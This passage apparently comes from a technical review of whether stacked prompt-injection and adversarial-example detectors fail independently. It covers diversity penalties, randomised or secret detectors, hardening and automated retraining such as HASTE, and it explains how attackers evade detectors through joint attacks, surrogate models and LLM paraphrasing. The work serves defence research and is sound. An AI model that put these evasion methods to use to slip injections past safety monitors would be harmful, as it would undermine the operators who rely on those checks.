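Even training detectors on separate data may not make their failures independent. In the digit experiment by Demontis and colleagues, attacks transferred between classifiers trained on different images. Singh and colleagues concluded from their image detectors that different architectures produced independent errors, while differently trained versions of one architecture did not. Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem cites an experiment on AI-written code in which combining models improved reliability by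 less than half of what would be expected if their errors were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

Varying the training data also helps against a different attack, poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training set. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset, so any one planted example will be missing from about 37% of the samples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) tried this on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, and called their preliminary results very promising. They did not test evasion, where the attacker changes only the text that the trained detector examines.

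### Different forms of the text

Detectors can also work on different representations of a text. Munirathinam's engine does this already with its rules, alignment and stylometry.

*ATHENA* (2020) proposes a more systematic version for images. It trains each classifier fᵢ on images altered by a different transformation tᵢ, and applies tᵢ to every new image *x* before fᵢ classifies it. The system combines the outputs fᵢ(tᵢ(x)), for example by majority vote. Each transformation works against only some attacks, and sets of two or three rarely cover them all, so the design calls for many.

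For text, one detector might receive the original, another a machine translation, and a third only the sequence of verbs. An odd string that misleads the first detector might not survive translation. But a transformation can only remove information, so any clue missing from the original will be missing from every version. An injection that reads like an ordinary request will probably still read like one in translation.

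### Losses that penalise shared weaknesses

An attack transfers well when two detectors' gradients point in similar directions, so a developer can penalise that similarity during training. For *m* detectors trained together, a simple form of the loss is

L = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(x, y) + λ · [2 / (m(m − 1))] · Σᵢ₍<ⱼ₎ cos(**g**ᵢ, **g**ⱼ), where **g**ᵢ = ∇ₓ ℓᵢ(x, y)

Here ℓᵢ(x, y) is detector *i*'s ordinary loss on a text *x* with label *y*, usually the cross-entropy. The gradient **g**ᵢ gives the direction of input change that raises that loss fastest. The cosine measures how closely two gradients align, and the sum and the fraction in front average it over every pair of detectors. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for lower similarity.

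Suppose two detectors have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, their gradients have a cosine of 0.8, and the weight λ on the cosine is 0.5. The total is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.62. If training lowers the cosine to 0.1 but raises the losses to 0.15 and 0.17, the total falls to 0.37. Minimizing the total therefore favors the second pair, although each of its detectors has a higher loss.

Three published methods, all developed for image classifiers, use different penalties:

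- ADP (2019) acts on the outputs. It trains the classifiers to agree on the correct class but to spread the remaining probability differently over the wrong ones. An injection detector with two labels has only one wrong class, so ADP has nothing to vary.
- DVERGE (2020) acts on fragile features. It alters a picture of a cat, say, until one classifier's internal features resemble those for a dog, though people still see a cat. It then trains the other classifiers to label the picture "cat", so they learn not to rely on the features that misled the first.
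- TRS (2021) penalises the size of the cosine, whether positive or negative. It also penalises large gradients near each training image, because gradients that are perpendicular at one point may line up a short distance away.

DVERGE and TRS reported that attacks transferred less between their classifiers than between those in earlier ensembles. In independent tests in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated ADP and 12 other published defences with attacks adapted to each.

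Low similarity between detectors does not guarantee good detection. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by Kuncheva and Whitaker, who found that measures of diversity are only imperfectly related to an ensemble's accuracy. A penalty on similarity could even keep one detector from using the best evidence of an attack because the other already uses it.

A developer also can't compute the penalty directly for text detectors with different tokenisers, because the detectors share no input vector. No developer of the injection detectors discussed here describes training with a diversity penalty, and there may be no published attempt as of October 2026.

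### Why weak defences did not add up

In 2017, combining defences looked like a promising way to protect image classifiers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them. It measured how much the attacker had to change an image as the square root of the summed squared changes to its pixel values.

Feature squeezing uses two steps designed to complement each other. One reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other smooths the image, which removes large changes to a few. The system flags an image if the classifier's output changes much after either step. An attack on the pair succeeded on every image. For handwritten digits, fooling the pair took a change 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. For small colour photographs, it took a smaller change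 than fooling colour reduction alone (0.60 compared with 0.95), probably because the earlier search had missed the best attack on colour reduction.

The second combination used specialist classifiers, each trained on a subset of the classes, and a generalist trained on all of them. The attack again succeeded on every image, with changes 81% larger than for a single classifier.

The third is closest to a stack of injection detectors. He et al. took three detectors of manipulated images that had not been designed to work together, and flagged an image if any of them did. Gong's detector is a separate classifier that takes the image as input. Metzen's uses activations from the protected network's inner layers, and Feinman's estimates how unusual the activations in its last hidden layer are. The attacker used a single objective that always targeted the highest of the three scores. The average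 change to an image needed for a successful attack rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, and remained imperceptible.

He and colleagues then built attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the others:

| Attack built against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

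Feinman's detector therefore added little to either of the others. Gong's and Metzen's detectors shared fewer failures, but the joint attack still beat them, so an attacker who targets two detectors together can beat both even when attacks transfer only moderately between them.

The result only partly applies to text. Having to make about 60% more change barely hinders an attacker when the change is invisible. The same relative increase might hinder a text attacker more, but none of the experiments with text detectors discussed here measured this.

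### Many classifiers in a spam filter

Spam filters faced adaptive attackers long before LLMs did. In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) reviewed the common claim that several classifiers are harder to evade than one, and found no clear theoretical or empirical support for it. They cite a counterexample from biometrics, where an impostor could defeat a system that checks several traits by faking only one. Their earlier work had found some evidence for the claim, but only under the any-flag rule, where a flag from one classifier is enough.

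They suggest that an ensemble may help for a different reason. A linear filter that relies heavily on a few words is easy to evade, because the attacker needs to change only those words. If L linear classifiers each learn from a random subset of the words, the average weight of word *i* is

wᵢ = (1/L) Σⱼ wᵢ⁽ʲ⁾

where wᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is its weight in classifier *j*. Classifiers that never see the most telling words have to rely on others, so the averaged weights may be more even. Suppose an attack contains five suspicious words and the threshold is 3. With weights of 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 6, and deleting one word brings it down to 2. With five weights of 1.2, the score is also 6, but the attacker has to delete three words.

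The averaged filter is still a single linear classifier, so this method makes one detector harder to evade but does not produce several that fail differently. Averaging may also reduce accuracy on ordinary spam. Biggio and colleagues describe their results only as "some hints on the potential usefulness" of ensembles.

### Choosing a detector at random

An operator can also keep several versions of a detector and choose one at random. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, modelled this as a game. The attacker gains *G* if an email gets through and pays *W* to edit it, so the expected profit from an edit is

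U = P(the edited email gets through) × G − W

In their example, G is 5 and the filter uses a lenient or a strict boundary with equal probability. The attacker can make an edit that gets past only the lenient boundary, which subtracts 3 from the payoff, or one that gets past both, which subtracts 6. An attacker who knows that the lenient boundary is in use makes the first edit and nets 5 − 3 = 2. An attacker who doesn't know which boundary is in use can expect 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 from the first edit and 5 − 6 = −1 from the second, and so does better by sending the email unedited, which the filter catches.

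The protection depends on edits taking a lot of effort. If the same edits take 1 and 2 units of effort, the thorough edit leaves the attacker a net gain of 3 and gets past both boundaries. An attacker who uses an LLM to rewrite injections is probably closer to this case.

Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin, which adds up the scores of 619 rules. They trained 100 sets of weights for the rules, each on a different random sample of 1,000 emails:

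| Situation | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| Spammer does not adapt | 0.97% |
| Spammer adapts and knows which weights are in use | 19.55% |
| Spammer adapts and knows only the 100 possible sets | 11.21% |

Hiding the choice prevented nearly half of the misses, and the false positive rate stayed at 0.69%. But Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by lowering rule scores rather than writing real emails, and they allowed the spammer only one move. In their 2010 paper, they called the underlying model's assumptions unrealistic and said the results had not been clear-cut.

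Repeated attempts weaken randomisation further. If a text gets past only one of two detectors and the operator picks a detector at random each time, the text gets through half the time. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97%. Under the any-flag rule, it would never get through. But random choice runs only one detector per text, and its false positive rate is the average of the detectors' rates.

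### Secret detectors and thresholds

An operator can instead choose one detector and keep it secret. Keeping only the threshold secret offers little protection if the detector is public, because an attacker can run a private copy and make extra edits until the score is far below any plausible threshold.

Keeping a detector secret denies the attacker an exact copy, but the attacker can still train a surrogate. If the secret detector is a public encoder fine-tuned on public injection data, the surrogate may closely resemble it, so the operator gains more by keeping unusual training data or an unusual method secret. Secrecy also helps across companies, because when thousands of applications run the same downloaded encoder at similar thresholds, one text that gets past it can get past all of them.

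### Evidence outside the text

Every method described so far lets the attacker control what the detector examines. A detector could also use facts that rewording can't change, such as whether a text arrived in the user's message or in a web page, whether the sender's address passed authentication, or how long an account has existed. These facts would supply some of the context that Siu and colleagues argue a text-only detector lacks.

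Suppose 80% of attacks come from unfamiliar senders. A rule that blocks every instruction from such senders would still catch those attacks if the attacker reworded them to evade every text detector. The rule would also block many harmless messages, so an operator would more likely use a lower detection threshold for unfamiliar senders or require approval before the agent acts on their instructions.

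Attackers can also get around a check on the source, for example by posting a comment on a trusted website or taking over a colleague's mailbox. This takes a different kind of work from rewording an injection to evade a text detector, so the two detectors' failures may overlap less. But none of the studies discussed here measured how often the two fail together.

### Hardening can align weaknesses

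A developer may prefer to make each detector as strong as possible. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible side effect of this approach. The paper studies defences that help an image classifier give the right answer despite an attack. Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked images, while purification cleans each image before classification.

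They first compared four classifier architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Small pixel changes designed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 did so every time, but fooled the other three ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average. Among the adversarially trained versions, attacks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time on the classifier they were built for and 5.8% of the time on the others. Adversarial training made the classifiers much harder to attack directly, but the attacks that still worked carried over better to other architectures. The image regions to which the classifiers remained sensitive also became more alike.

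Sharing an architecture did not have this effect by itself. Attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and attacks built on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

The purification results are more dramatic. Wang and colleagues built attacks through DDIM, a purifier that cleans images with a diffusion model, and sent them unchanged to systems with other purifiers. For comparison, they also used an averaging filter as the surrogate. These are some of the success rates:

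| Target purifier | Ordinary attack, no purifier considered | Attack built through averaging filter | Attack built through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 100% (direct attack) | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The paper's headline average success rate for the DDIM attack, 80.4%, includes a classifier with no purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. All the systems used the same classifier, so the attack had to mislead only that classifier and survive different kinds of cleaning. Wang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifiers, but it makes the result weak evidence about detectors that each make their own decision.

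They also explicitly exclude detectors that flag attacks. They expect such a detector to behave like an ordinary two-class classifier and not to produce transfer the same way, but they do not test this. Their experiments use only attacks on images.

If something similar happened with text detectors, hardening them would reduce each detector's misses but make those misses more correlated. Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of attacks independently, so 9% get past both. Hardening cuts each miss rate to 12%, but both detectors now rely on the same robust evidence, and their misses have a correlation of 0.7. The share of attacks that get past both is then 0.12² + 0.7 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 8.8%, barely lower than before hardening.

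In Wang and colleagues' classifier tests, adversarial training raised average transfer by three percentage points but cut the success of direct attacks by far more, so an operator with one detector should clearly prefer the hardened version. An operator with several detectors has to measure whether hardening also lowers their joint miss rate. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers make each defence robust and also give the defences different weaknesses. They warn that switching between defences at random may fail if all of them share a weakness.

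### Retraining on missed attacks

Developers usually harden a text detector by training it on attacks it missed. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks automated this in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*. They started from about 4,500 attacks, set 1,000 aside for testing and had GPT-4o write variations on the rest. Protect AI's first DeBERTa detector then scored the new prompts, and those it misclassified became examples for the next round. In some versions, the software also paraphrased the prompts or changed their spacing, capitals and format.

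The attacks quickly became harder to detect. In the most aggressive version, which combined missed attacks with paraphrasing, the original detector's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 37.0% in one round and to 31.8% after ten.

Retraining on ten rounds of prompts raised accuracy on the held-out test from 82.1% to between 92.8% and 94.4%, depending on the version. The missed attacks may not have caused the gain, because paraphrasing without collecting them did about as well, reaching 93.9% after five rounds. Most of the improvement was on harmless prompts. The next table shows accuracy before and after five rounds for the version that eventually scored highest. In the last two columns, the software had altered the test prompts as well.

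| Test prompts | Original detector | Retrained | Original, altered prompts | Retrained, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70.4% | 90.3% | 27.6% | 90.3% |
| Obfuscated attacks | 92.8% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% |
| Attacks with a disguised goal | 95.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| Role-play attacks | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| Other attacks | 94.5% | 95.3% | 92.1% | 81.9% |

The original detector flagged 72% of altered harmless prompts, so it apparently treated the alterations themselves as signs of an attack. Retraining corrected this, but the detector then missed more altered attacks. On role-play attacks, the miss rate rose from 1.6% to 11.8%. (The paper gives identical figures for a version trained without altered prompts, so some entries may be mistaken.)

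Chen and colleagues report no new attack against the retrained detectors. They argue that training on more evasive prompts suggests the detectors will stay robust for longer, but concede that their test may not be sensitive enough to show it. An adaptive attacker would start from the retrained detector and look for what it still misses, as Jahed and Alouani did with their retrained probes.

They also retrained only one model and left other architectures to future work. If an operator retrains several detectors on one shared pool of missed attacks, the detectors will have more training data in common, which could make their remaining misses more alike. Training each detector only on its own misses would keep the data more separate, but an attack that one detector has learned to catch may still get past the others.
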